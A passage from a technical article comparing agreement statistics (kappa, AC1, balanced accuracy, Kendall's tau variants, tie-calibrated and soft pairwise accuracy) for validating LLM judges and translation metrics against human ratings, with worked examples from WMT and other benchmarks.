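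Supporters of AC1 have good reason to want a steadier statistic than kappa. *Query-Document Dense Vectors* compares GPT-4o's relevance judgments with human ones in small clusters of similar queries and documents. Many of these clusters contain almost nothing relevant, and in those kappa falls towards 0 while AC1 still varies from cluster to cluster. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which covers legal search, uses AC2, a weighted version of AC1, for the same reason. The variation in AC1 doesn't by itself show that it measures the judge's skill, because AC1 mostly follows raw agreement when nearly everything in a cluster is irrelevant. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and doesn't repair the original measurement.

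None of these statistics corrects for the exclusion of ties. On the full table from the running example, kappa, pi and alpha are all 0.43, PABAK is 0.46 and AC1 is 0.47. Dropping every tie raises all five to about 0.76.

### Balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue against correcting for chance at all. Their judges decide whether a reply violates a rule, and researchers use the results to compare how often different models do so. If human labels are the truth, they argue, what matters is how often the judge is right on each class:

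balanced accuracy = (share of violations caught + share of acceptable replies passed) / 2

A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The two shares don't depend on how common violations are, as long as violations don't become harder or easier to spot.

The argument for this average comes from what an imperfect judge does to a comparison. Suppose a model breaks the rule in a share x of its replies. The judge will report a rate of

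(share of violations caught × x) + (false alarm rate × (1 − x))

If two models' violation rates differ by 10 points, the difference measured with the judge will be 10 points times Youden's J, which is the share of violations the judge catches minus its false alarm rate. With a J of 0.6, the measured difference is 6 points. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2.

Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 replies, of which 83 are violations:

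| | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 85% | 81% | 0.38 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 90% | 75% | 0.42 |

The kappas, calculated here from the counts, rank the judges in the same order as plain accuracy. Collot and colleagues conclude that judge A is the right choice because it preserves more of the true difference between models.

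However, judge A's extra false alarms also add noise. Suppose two models break the rule in 5% and 10% of replies, and each is tested on 1,000 replies. The measured difference would average 3.1 points with judge A and 2.5 points with judge B, but each is about 1.7 times its standard error, so the judges are equally good at telling these two models apart. Judge B would be better if violations were rarer.

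The paper also reports a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. In 75% of scenarios, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1, a common score based on the positive class. The simulation didn't include kappa. It also drew each judge's error rates at random from 0 to 100%, so many of the judges were worse than guessing, which is unlikely among judges anyone would seriously consider.

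Balanced accuracy has other limits. It requires treating one set of labels as correct, whereas kappa treats human and judge alike. It is also unstable when the rare class has very few examples. If the sample contains only five violations, one more miss lowers balanced accuracy by 10 points. It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's replies, which is false if the judge favours replies from models in its own family.

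Collot and colleagues limit their case to judges that score one reply at a time. They consider plain accuracy suitable for pairwise judging because its labels are naturally balanced. That is true of A and B, but ties are a third label and can be more or less common than the other two. In the running table, the judge matches 75% of the human's As, 75% of the Bs and 20% of the ties, for a balanced accuracy of 57%. Without ties, balanced accuracy is 88%.

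### "Moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect"

Many validation studies describe kappa values in words, using a scale Landis and Koch published in 1977: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide.

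The figures in this section show why these words don't mark a fixed standard. Agreement in the running table is "moderate" with ordinary kappa and "substantial" with quadratic weights or without ties. Agreement between Gwet's two raters, who are each right 95% of the time, is "almost perfect" when half the items are fails, "moderate" when 5% are and "slight" when 1% are. In the study by Norman and colleagues, all 21 judges have "fair" or "moderate" agreement on MT-Bench and "substantial" or "almost perfect" agreement on RewardBench.

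Some studies apply Landis and Koch's scale to statistics it wasn't made for. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark, reports 91% agreement between annotators and an AC1 of 0.879, and uses the scale to describe its AC1 values as "substantial to near-perfect". From those two figures, kappa would be around 0.65. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the labels this way because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate" on the scale) and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial").

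Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" can also mislead because they don't account for how hard the task is. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on whether an answer matched a reference answer. This task is fairly clear-cut, and human annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other. A judge with a kappa of 0.65 would be labelled "substantial" on this task but would still fall well short of the human annotators. On So's ambiguous safety reports, the two people reached only 0.557, so a "moderate" judge at 0.550 did about as well as they did.

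## Rank correlations and accuracy that counts ties

Kappa measures whether a human and a judge give the same label, while a rank correlation measures whether they put the answers in the same order. A judge that scores every answer one point lower than the human does can therefore still get a perfect correlation. Two answers with equal scores have no order, and the usual statistics handle these ties in different ways. Switching statistics can move the same judge from first place to nearly last.

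### Five kinds of pair

Researchers who validate automatic metrics mostly use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation built from pairs of answers. With pointwise scores, they go through every pair of scored answers. With pairwise judging, each comparison is already a pair, so the running table of 100 comparisons gives these counts:

- **Concordant pairs (C = 60):** human and judge pick the same winner.
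- **Discordant pairs (D = 8):** they pick opposite winners.
- **Human-only ties (H = 16):** the human calls a tie and the judge picks a winner.
- **Judge-only ties (J = 12):** the judge calls a tie and the human picks a winner.
- **Shared ties (S = 4):** both call a tie.

Every version of tau rewards concordant pairs and penalises discordant ones. The versions differ in what they do with the other 32 pairs:

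| Statistic | Formula | Human-only tie | Judge-only tie | Shared tie | Running table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (C − D) / all pairs | half right | half right | half right | 0.52 |
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + J)) | pulls towards 0 | pulls towards 0 | dropped | 0.63 |
| WMT 2010 version | (C − D − J) / (C + D + J) | dropped | wrong | dropped | 0.50 |
| WMT 2013 version | (C − D) / (C + D) | dropped | dropped | dropped | 0.76 |
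| WMT 2014 version | (C − D) / (C + D + J) | dropped | half right | dropped | 0.65 |
| Accuracy counting ties | (C + S) / all pairs | wrong | wrong | right | 0.64 |
| Accuracy as a tau | (C + S − D − H − J) / all pairs | wrong | wrong | right | 0.28 |

Accuracy counting ties is the same as all-pairs agreement. The other statistics, apart from tau-b, rescale an agreement proportion p to 2p − 1. The 2013 version of tau rescales the 88% agreement from dropping every tie, and the 2010 version rescales the 75% from dropping only human ties. The 2014 version rescales the 82.5% from tossing a coin whenever the judge calls a tie. A paper that reports 88% agreement and a tau of 0.76 may therefore be reporting the same result twice.

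The machine translation workshop WMT has used most of these. According to Deutsch and colleagues, it used the 2010 version until 2012 and again from 2017 to 2020, the 2013 version for one year, the 2014 version from 2014 to 2016, and tau-b in 2021 and 2022. None of these versions gives a metric credit for recognising a human tie. In 2010 the organisers didn't want to penalise small differences in a metric's scores when the human called a tie, and later they discarded close pairs anyway under their minimum-gap rule.

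The 2010 version counts a judge-only tie as a reversal, so a judge scores higher on average by guessing than by declaring a tie. In the running table, tossing a coin for the 12 judge-only ties would raise the expected score from 0.50 to 0.65.

### Pearson and Spearman

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It depends on the size of the differences, so mistaking a 2 for a 9 lowers the correlation more than mistaking an 8 for a 9. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks instead of scores, where each tied answer gets the average of the ranks the tied answers would have filled.

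Pearson's correlation has no special rule for ties. It treats a tie as a difference of zero, which is almost the same as a difference of 0.01. This is sensible when scores are finely graded, but one extreme value can dominate the result. Deutsch and colleagues give an invented example in which adding a single distant point raises Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's is 0.82.

In the running table, scoring A as 1, a tie as 0 and B as −1 gives 0.63 for Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, tau-b and the quadratically weighted kappa. The four match because the human and the judge each choose A as often as B. They would usually differ if the verdicts were less evenly split.

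### Missing every tie and still getting a perfect score

Deutsch and colleagues proposed the accuracy that WMT now uses, since human ties made up about half of the 2022 data. They use six translations of one sentence to show what goes wrong when a statistic ignores ties:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| First metric | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| Second metric | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Six translations make 15 pairs, and the human rated six of those pairs as ties. The first metric reproduces all six ties, and its only error is reversing the order of the last two translations. The second metric orders the nine untied pairs correctly but misses every tie.

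| Statistic | First metric (1 error) | Second metric (6 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WMT 2010, 2013 and 2014 versions | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pearson | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Spearman | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy counting ties | 93% | 60% |

The Pearson and Spearman figures here were calculated from the scores. All three WMT versions give the second metric a perfect score, and tau-b is nearly the same for both metrics. Only accuracy is much higher for the first metric.

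Which metric is better depends on the use. Someone who wants to pick the best of the six translations would do better with the second metric, which ranks that translation first, whereas the first metric would pick the second best. Accuracy is the better statistic if the metric also needs to recognise equally good translations, as it does when most of them contain no errors.

### Sentences that drop out of the average

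Tau-b is undefined for a sentence if the metric or the human gives all its translations the same score, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are also undefined in this case. Such sentences drop out of the average over sentences, which is how rounding a metric's scores into a few buckets could raise its correlation.

A developer could have used this to do better in the 2022 competition, because WMT didn't take the number of remaining sentences into account.

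Leaving out sentences where tau-b is undefined also affected the results when nobody was trying to exploit it. MaTESe, a metric that marks errors in a translation and adds up penalties, gives many translations the same score. Its average tau-b for English–German was 0.281, ahead of 0.270 for Metric-X, a metric with finely graded scores. But MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the 773 sentences where both had a value, Metric-X scored higher, at 0.296 to MaTESe's 0.281.

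Assigning a correlation of 0 to sentences where it is undefined would keep them in the average but penalise a metric for predicting ties that the human also gave. Accuracy avoids this problem because it is always defined.

### Choosing a threshold for ties

Counting ties puts metrics with finely graded scores at a disadvantage. They almost never give two translations the same score, so they rarely match a human tie. The same problem lowered the all-pairs agreement of Fan and colleagues' judge of scientific figures.

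In their analysis of the 2022 English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues included a dummy metric that calls every pair a tie. It ranked 4th of 18 under plain accuracy, ahead of Metric-X in 11th, because people had tied more than half the pairs.

Their remedy is tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold. The threshold is specific to each metric, and an algorithm finds it:

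1. List every pair of translations with the difference between the metric's two scores, and sort the list from smallest to largest.
2. Start with a threshold of 0, so that only equal scores are tied, and calculate accuracy.
3. Raise the threshold to the next difference on the list, turn the pairs with that difference into ties, and recalculate.
4. After reaching the largest difference, keep the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

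For the second metric in the six-translation example, the steps work out as follows:

| Threshold | Pairs that become ties | Of these, tied by the human | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 15 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 10 of 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 of 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 of 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 of 15 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 15 |

Calibration raises accuracy from 60% to 67%, still far below the first metric's 93%. It also produces some strange ties. With a threshold of 1, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not tie with each other.

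The choice of statistic had a large effect on the 2022 English–German ranking. GEMBA-GPT-4 is an early LLM judge that asks GPT-4 for a quality score:

| Metric | Pairs with equal scores | Tau-b | WMT 2010 version | Accuracy | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 70% | 1st | 15th | 3rd | 6th |
| MaTESe | 72% | 2nd | 16th | 1st | 4th |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 4th | 1st | 11th | 1st |
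| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 5th | 2nd | 12th | 3rd |
| Always a tie | 100% | 17th | 18th | 4th | 18th |

Metrics with many ties score well under tau-b, partly because their hardest sentences are left out of the calculation. They score badly under the 2010 version, which counts their ties as reversals. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random raised its score under the 2010 version from −0.46 to about 0.15.

Calibrated accuracy correctly ranks the dummy metric last, but the dummy still scores 53.4%, against 60.5% for the top-ranked Metric-X. Anyone who sees the 60.5% without that baseline will misjudge how much Metric-X adds.

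Deutsch and colleagues also suggest splitting accuracy into separate figures for ties and winners. In the running table, 4 of the judge's 16 ties match a human tie (25%), and the judge finds 4 of the human's 20 ties (20%). When the judge picks a winner, it matches the human's verdict 71% of the time, the figure from dropping the judge's ties. It finds 75% of the human's winners, the figure from dropping the human's ties. These four figures show that the judge is weak on ties, which the overall accuracy of 64% does not. By contrast, the metric COMET-22, with calibration, was better at predicting ties than at picking winners.

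### Is calibration another form of inflation?

The algorithm picks the threshold that gives the best result on the test data, so the reported agreement may be too high. Choosing a minimum gap or a judge's prompt this way would carry the same risk.

Deutsch and colleagues took the tie threshold for the metric BLEURT-20 from one year's data and applied it to another's. For English–German, the best thresholds for 2021 and 2022 differed by 0.03, and using the wrong year's threshold changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese–English, the threshold didn't carry over, probably because human raters judged 23% of pairs to be tied in 2021 and 41% in 2022, so predicting ties could barely improve a metric's accuracy in 2021.

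The researchers reply that calibration is meant for comparing metrics, and that the comparison is fair if every metric gets its best threshold on the same data. They add that other evaluation methods also optimise on the test set, for example when choosing how to divide translated speech into sentences.

The reply holds up to a point for a ranking, but not for a claim about one judge. If a validation study reports that its judge agrees with people on 64% of comparisons after calibration, readers will expect about 64% on new data, but the figure may change if the rate of human ties is different. A study of a single judge should set the threshold on one sample and report agreement on another.

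Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) showed in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that the comparison between metrics isn't entirely fair either. They took GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4 judge that produces a limited set of scores because it counts errors, and added random noise to its scores. The noise was too small to change the order of any two different scores, so it only broke ties at random. A fair test should rank the noisy copy no higher than the original.

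They then varied the share of human ties in the 2023 Chinese–English data. When human ties were scarce, the noisy copy did significantly better than the original. With no human ties, the noisy copy ranked second among the metrics compared, while the original ranked second to last.

Calibration can add ties but can't remove them, so a metric with coarse scores always keeps at least the ties it started with. A metric with finely graded scores can be given whatever number of ties works best for the data. For GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, the best threshold stayed at exactly 0 until the share of human ties reached 39% of pairs. Humans tie 15% to 53% of pairs in real WMT test sets, so the problem can arise in practice.

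In the running table too, breaking all 16 of the judge's ties at random would raise its accuracy, from 64% to 66%. The judge would lose credit for the 4 ties that match human ties, but about 6 of the other 12 would become correct picks. In general, breaking ties at random raises accuracy whenever fewer than a third of the judge's ties match a human tie. LLM judges that score on a short scale could easily fall below that third.

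Perrella and colleagues prefer to calibrate the threshold on separate data, so that it isn't fitted to the test itself. This is only a partial solution, because it favours finely graded metrics if the two samples have similar shares of human ties and penalises them if the shares differ. They also suggest working out what a given score difference means for each metric and setting the threshold from that, which would make scores easier to interpret.

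### Accuracy for whole systems

Many people use a metric or a judge to compare two systems rather than two answers. To measure agreement with humans in this case, researchers average each system's scores and count how often the metric and human scores favor the same system. Averages are seldom exactly equal, so ties are rare, but a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10.

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, replace the yes-or-no count with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, they shuffle which system produced which translation 1,000 times and calculate how often chance alone gives the first system a lead at least as large as the real one. This share, p, is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and near 0.5 if the two can't be separated. They calculate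 p from the human scores and again from the metric's:

soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of systems of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Suppose the human scores slightly favour the first system (p = 0.45) and a metric slightly favours the second (p = 0.55). The metric scores 0 on this pair under ordinary pairwise accuracy and 0.90 under the soft version. A metric that strongly favours the first system (p = 0.02) scores 1 under the ordinary version but only 0.57 under the soft one. The soft version uses the same formula as *GDPval*'s half-credit rule, except that the two scores can take any value between 0 and 1. An uninformative metric therefore scores around 0.5 instead of 0.

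Ordinary pairwise accuracy also can't separate metrics well, because it has few possible values. In the 2022 English–German data, 21 metrics had only 11 different scores, and five metrics shared one score. The soft version gave each metric a different score and raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163.

In 2024, WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy for systems and kept calibrated accuracy for individual translations. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (2024), which reports that year's results, describes the focus on pairwise accuracy as closer to how people use metrics.

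### LLM judges at WMT in 2025

The 2025 round used the same two statistics and included 12 general-purpose LLMs as judges, which scored translations without any special training. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report very different results for systems and for individual translations. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations:

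| Metric or judge | Systems: rank | Systems: soft pairwise accuracy | Translations: rank | Translations: calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 0.849 | 18 | 48.9% |
| Claude 4 | 2 | 0.833 | 31 | 35.2% |
| chrF (counts shared character sequences) | 4 | 0.789 | 2 | 55.4% |
| Dummy that sees only the source text | 19 | 0.509 | 37 | 19.3% |

(Metrics that the test can't separate share a rank.)

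Lavie and colleagues call the success of simple formulas such as chrF surprising. They suggest harder and longer source texts and a wider range of languages as possible reasons, and ask for further analysis.

Ties probably explain part of it. The dummy metric never sees the translation, so it gives all translations of a text the same score and is right only when people called a tie. Its 19.3% accuracy should therefore equal the average share of human ties. A judge that never called a tie and picked winners at random would be right on half of the remaining pairs, or about 40% of all pairs. Eleven of the 12 LLM judges scored below that, including Claude 4, although it was one of the best at ranking systems.

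A judge with real skill can hardly do worse than a coin toss unless it gives many translations the same score. Perrella and colleagues warned about this situation, in which scores are coarse, human ties are few and the calibration can't remove ties. The ranking doesn't show that Claude 4 is worse than chrF at telling two translations apart, because the prompt may have led it to use few different scores. Researchers could check this by averaging over the judge's score probabilities or by asking it for a direct comparison.

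Switching from soft to ordinary pairwise accuracy made little difference to the 2025 system ranking. It mainly reduced precision, cutting the number of distinct rank groups from 20 to 10.

### Does the size of a difference matter?

Accuracy gives the same weight to trivial and disastrous differences between two translations. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, consider this a flaw, although Deutsch also led the study that proposed accuracy counting ties. They instead calculate the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores for every pair of translations of the same sentence, then compute a single Pearson correlation between the two sets of differences across all pairs.

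They tested it with a metric that uses only the translation, not the original text. Such a metric can detect clumsy language but not a wrong meaning, so it should do badly. In the 2024 English–German data, it ranked 6th of 26 under calibrated accuracy and 16th under the new statistic.

They also evaluated a second and third round of human annotation as if they were metrics. In the 2023 English–German data, these annotations ranked 5th and 8th under calibrated accuracy, behind several automatic metrics, but 1st and 2nd under the new statistic. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) also treats human annotations as metrics, using several years of WMT data.

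To explain the difference, Dilanni and Deutsch built an ideal detector for each type of translation error. Detectors of frequent errors tended to score well under accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.66 with the number of errors and 0.30 with their severity). Detectors of serious errors tended to score well under the new statistic, the correlation of differences (0.40 with number and 0.74 with severity). Accuracy therefore suits someone who cares how often a judge is right, while the correlation of differences suits someone who mainly wants to avoid large mistakes. However, a single extreme score can distort the correlation of differences, as it can any Pearson correlation.

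No one knows the true ranking of the metrics, so researchers can't check these statistics directly. Instead, they check whether a statistic ranks human annotators near the top and deliberately degraded metrics near the bottom. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on the annotators being good and the degraded metrics being bad. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no way to prove their own method fairer.

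### Five names for one number

Many judges only pass or fail a reply. Papers sometimes report Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations for such data, along with the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that all five are equal when there are only two possible values, provided the human and the judge each use both.

Suppose human and judge both pass a replies and both fail d, while the human alone passes b and the judge alone passes c. Then:

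phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The Matthews coefficient has the same formula as phi, which is Pearson's correlation with a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. All the fails share one average rank and all the passes share another, so the ranks also take only two values. Replacing two values with two others in the same order doesn't change Pearson's correlation, so Spearman's correlation equals phi too.

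Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of replies. A pair is concordant if one reply passed with both raters and the other failed with both, which gives ad pairs. It is discordant if the human passed only one reply and the judge passed only the other, which gives bc pairs. The human's verdicts differ on (a + b)(c + d) pairs and the judge's on (a + c)(b + d). Putting these counts into the tau-b formula gives phi again.

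Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with a = 40, b = 10, c = 20 and d = 30. All five coefficients are 0.408, so a paper that lists them as five results presents one piece of evidence as if it were five.

Cohen's kappa is 0.400, slightly lower than phi, because the human passed 50% of replies and the judge passed 60%. Kappa has the same numerator as phi, apart from a factor of 2, and is never further from 0. The two are equal only when human and judge pass the same share of replies. Reporting kappa with phi therefore shows whether the pass rates differ, though reporting the pass rates themselves shows this more plainly.

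With three possible verdicts, the coefficients differ, but not always by much. Rao and Callison-Burch tabulate verdicts from judges that may answer "cannot assess". If that answer is placed halfway between "not met" and "met", we calculate from their counts a Pearson correlation of 0.367, a Spearman correlation of 0.370 and a tau-b of 0.346. Listing all three would still add almost no evidence. It makes sense to report more than one coefficient when scores are finely graded, because the coefficients can then differ a lot. For example, one judge's scores may have a noisy linear relationship with human scores, while another judge may order the answers perfectly but on a curved scale.

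### Order or pass mark

Rank statistics are more useful than kappa when only the order of the answers matters. Suppose a human gives 40 answers scores from 2 to 5, ten of each, and a judge scores every answer one point lower. They never give the same score, so agreement is 0% and kappa is −0.23. Tau-b, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are all 1. Anyone who wants to rank models or pick the best answer can use this judge as it is, but would wrongly reject it if they relied on kappa.

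Now suppose answers need a 4 to pass. The human passes 20 of the 40 and the judge passes 10. Agreement on pass or fail is 75% and kappa is 0.50, because the judge fails half of the answers that should pass. A correlation of 1 on the original scores would not reveal this problem. Lowering the judge's pass mark to 3 fixes it here by making every verdict match, but researchers will only find that fix if they look at the scores as well as the order.

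*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a legal benchmark, had an LLM judge grade answers to German law exams out of 100 and convert the result to the official scale of 0 to 18, where 4 is the lowest pass. The judge's grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 with human grades. The ranking of the systems was stable across six judges.

The pass rates are more sensitive to the judge's strictness than the ranking is, because many systems score close to the pass mark of 50 out of 100. On 581 published exam cases, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49.7 points and passed 46%, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite averaged 44.6 and passed 26%. A judge that was five points too strict with every system would not change the ranking, but if these two systems are a guide, it would lower some pass rates by about 20 percentage points.

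A shift in severity is sure to preserve the ranking only if it is the same for every system. A judge that is five points stricter with one system than with the others can change the order. This can happen even when the correlation over all the answers is high, so researchers who want to rank systems should also compare the judge's average score with the human average for each system.

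## Agreement among people as the yardstick

The same kappa can be poor on an easy task and good on a hard one, so researchers usually compare a judge's agreement with humans to the agreement between human raters. A judge that agrees with an expert as often as a second expert does seems good enough to replace that second expert.

Human-human agreement isn't a ceiling, though. Suppose two people each match the true label 75% of the time on a two-way choice, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

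0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

If each person is right 75% of the time, a judge that is always right would agree with each of them 75% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other by being more accurate than they are. It can also do so by sharing their mistakes, such as preferring the longer answer, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two cases.

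### Comparisons that aren't like for like

The human figure is only useful if researchers calculate it in the same way as the judge's. Suppose a second person also rates the 100 comparisons in the running table. The two people choose the same winner 64 times and opposite winners 8 times, and both call a tie 8 times:

| | Ties included | Ties by either side dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and first person | 64% | 88% |
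| Second person and first person | 72% | 89% |

The judge scores 8 points below the second person when ties are included, but the two are almost level when ties are dropped. A study that dropped ties for the judge but kept them for the people would report 88% agreement for the judge and 72% for the people, which would make the judge seem far better than a human.

Applying the same tie rule to agreement among experts and agreement between a judge and an expert can still leave different comparisons in each group. On the first part of MT-Bench, dropping ties left 66% of the votes between experts but only 48% of those between Claude-v1 and an expert, so Claude-v1's agreement rate may be based on easier comparisons.

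A human agreement figure from another dataset is an even worse yardstick. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among human annotators on 20 datasets and found Krippendorff's alphas from 0.01 to 0.90. Even within one field, the choice of items and raters matters. Nagl and colleagues, who built the benchmark of German law exams, cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginner-level exams. On a scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. The range among 23 graders is naturally wider than the gap between two, so a judge that came within 3 points of one grader would look misleadingly good beside that figure. Nagl and colleagues instead collected three blind reviews for each of the 45 solutions on which they checked their judge. They excluded reviews by the task writers from the human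 agreement figure because the writers knew the intended solution.

### One person against a majority

Many studies compare the judge with the majority of several raters, but compare the raters with each other one at a time. This favours the judge, because a majority is more accurate than its members. With three independent raters who are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

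0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84.4%

A judge that is also right 75% of the time agrees with this majority in

0.75 × 0.844 + 0.25 × 0.156 = 67.2%

of cases. The judge is exactly as good as each rater but appears almost 5 points better than the 62.5% between two people. The gap grows with the number of raters:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person and another | 62.5% |
| Judge and one person | 62.5% |
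| Judge and the majority of three | 67.2% |
| Judge and the majority of five | 69.8% |
| Judge and the majority of a very large group | 75% |
| One person and a majority of three that includes their own vote | 81.3% |

The last row shows the opposite error. Each rater's own vote counts toward the majority, so comparing raters with that majority makes them look better than an equally accurate judge.

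In Bamberger and colleagues' study of arguments for banning single-use plastics, the judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, while two people matched each other 56% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. Most of this 16-point gap probably arises because a majority is easier to match than a single person. If every pair of arguments split people 67% to 33%, two random people would agree 56% of the time, and one person would match the majority 67% of the time. If some pairs of arguments split people more evenly than others, but two people still agreed 56% of the time overall, one person would match the majority slightly less often.

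The judge's 72% should therefore be compared with a human figure of at most 67%. The judge's figure also comes from only 50 pairs. If it matched the majority on 36 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 83%, so the judge may be no better than a typical participant at predicting what most people prefer.

Comparing the judge with each person separately, then averaging the results, avoids the problem. The majority is still a reasonable target for a researcher who wants to know what most people think, and it should be drawn from as many people as possible. In that case, the human agreement figure should come from comparing each person with the majority of the others.

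### When more than one rating is reasonable

All these comparisons assume that each rater has one verdict on each item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater may consider several ratings reasonable. Most studies use forced choice, where the rater has to pick one rating. The alternative is a response set, where the rater marks every rating that could reasonably apply.

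Suppose people have to decide whether a reply is toxic. Of these people, 30% think only "yes" is reasonable, 30% think only "no" is, and 40% think either is. If a quarter of the last group answer "yes" when forced to choose, 40% of all the answers are "yes" and the majority label is "not toxic". If three quarters do, 60% are "yes" and the label is "toxic". The majority label can therefore change even though nobody's opinion of the reply has.

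An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, expresses this as an equation:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give after careful thought. E adds lapses of attention, F describes how raters reduce a set to one choice, and O is the distribution of ratings that researchers see. Researchers can't recover θ from O without knowing E and F. The model simplifies by assuming that E and F are the same for all raters.

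LLM judges also have to resolve these doubtful cases, and they may do so differently from people. An invented set of 100 replies, each rated "toxic" or "not toxic", shows how this can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge. Only one rating is reasonable for 60 of the replies, and both are reasonable for the other 40. When forced to choose, people call all 40 "not toxic".

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
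|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear replies | 60 | 50 |
| Forced choice on the other 40 | toxic | not toxic |
| Agreement with forced-choice labels | 60% | 90% |
| Response set on the other 40 | both | "not toxic" only |
| Agreement with response sets | 100% | 50% |

Judge 2 scores much higher on forced-choice agreement. But if the judge's job is to block every reply that people could reasonably call toxic, judge 1 makes the right decision on all 100 replies and judge 2 on only 50.

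Guerdan and colleagues compare several ways of combining ratings. Researchers can reduce each item to a single label, such as the majority vote, and then calculate the share of matches or a kappa. They can also keep the share of raters who chose each option and measure how far the judge's distribution is from the human one. With response sets, which contain every option a rater considers reasonable, they can record the share of raters who include each option. These shares can add up to more than 100% because a rater can include several options.

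The researchers then test how well the chosen judge performs its task. One task is filtering, where they measure how often the judge and people make the same decision to allow or block an output. Another is estimating how common a property is, such as the share of toxic replies or, in pairwise judging, a model's win rate. Both require a cut-off, such as counting a reply as toxic if at least half of raters would.

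Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, the judges chosen by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, though the typical loss was smaller. The comparison treats the response sets as the truth about what people think. This is reasonable when doubt matters, as in a cautious safety filter, but less so when a user has to pick one of two answers and only that choice matters.

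A tie option can record doubt too, if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever either verdict would be reasonable. The MT-Bench instruction to call ties sparingly probably turned some doubtful cases into votes for A or B. Researchers who let raters express doubt through ties and then drop the ties lose that information.

### The alternative annotator test

Putting two agreement figures side by side doesn't settle whether a judge can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the question into a statistical test that avoids the majority effect:

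1. At least three people and the judge label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the judge's label, and the share who gave the label of the person left out. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.
3. Give the judge a point if it matches the others at least as well as the person does. Give the person a point if they match the others at least as well as the judge does. If the two do equally well, both get a point.
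4. Average the points over all items. This gives one figure for the judge, ρ(judge), and one for the person, ρ(person).
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ(judge) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε, where ε is a tolerance. If so, the judge wins against that person.
6. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

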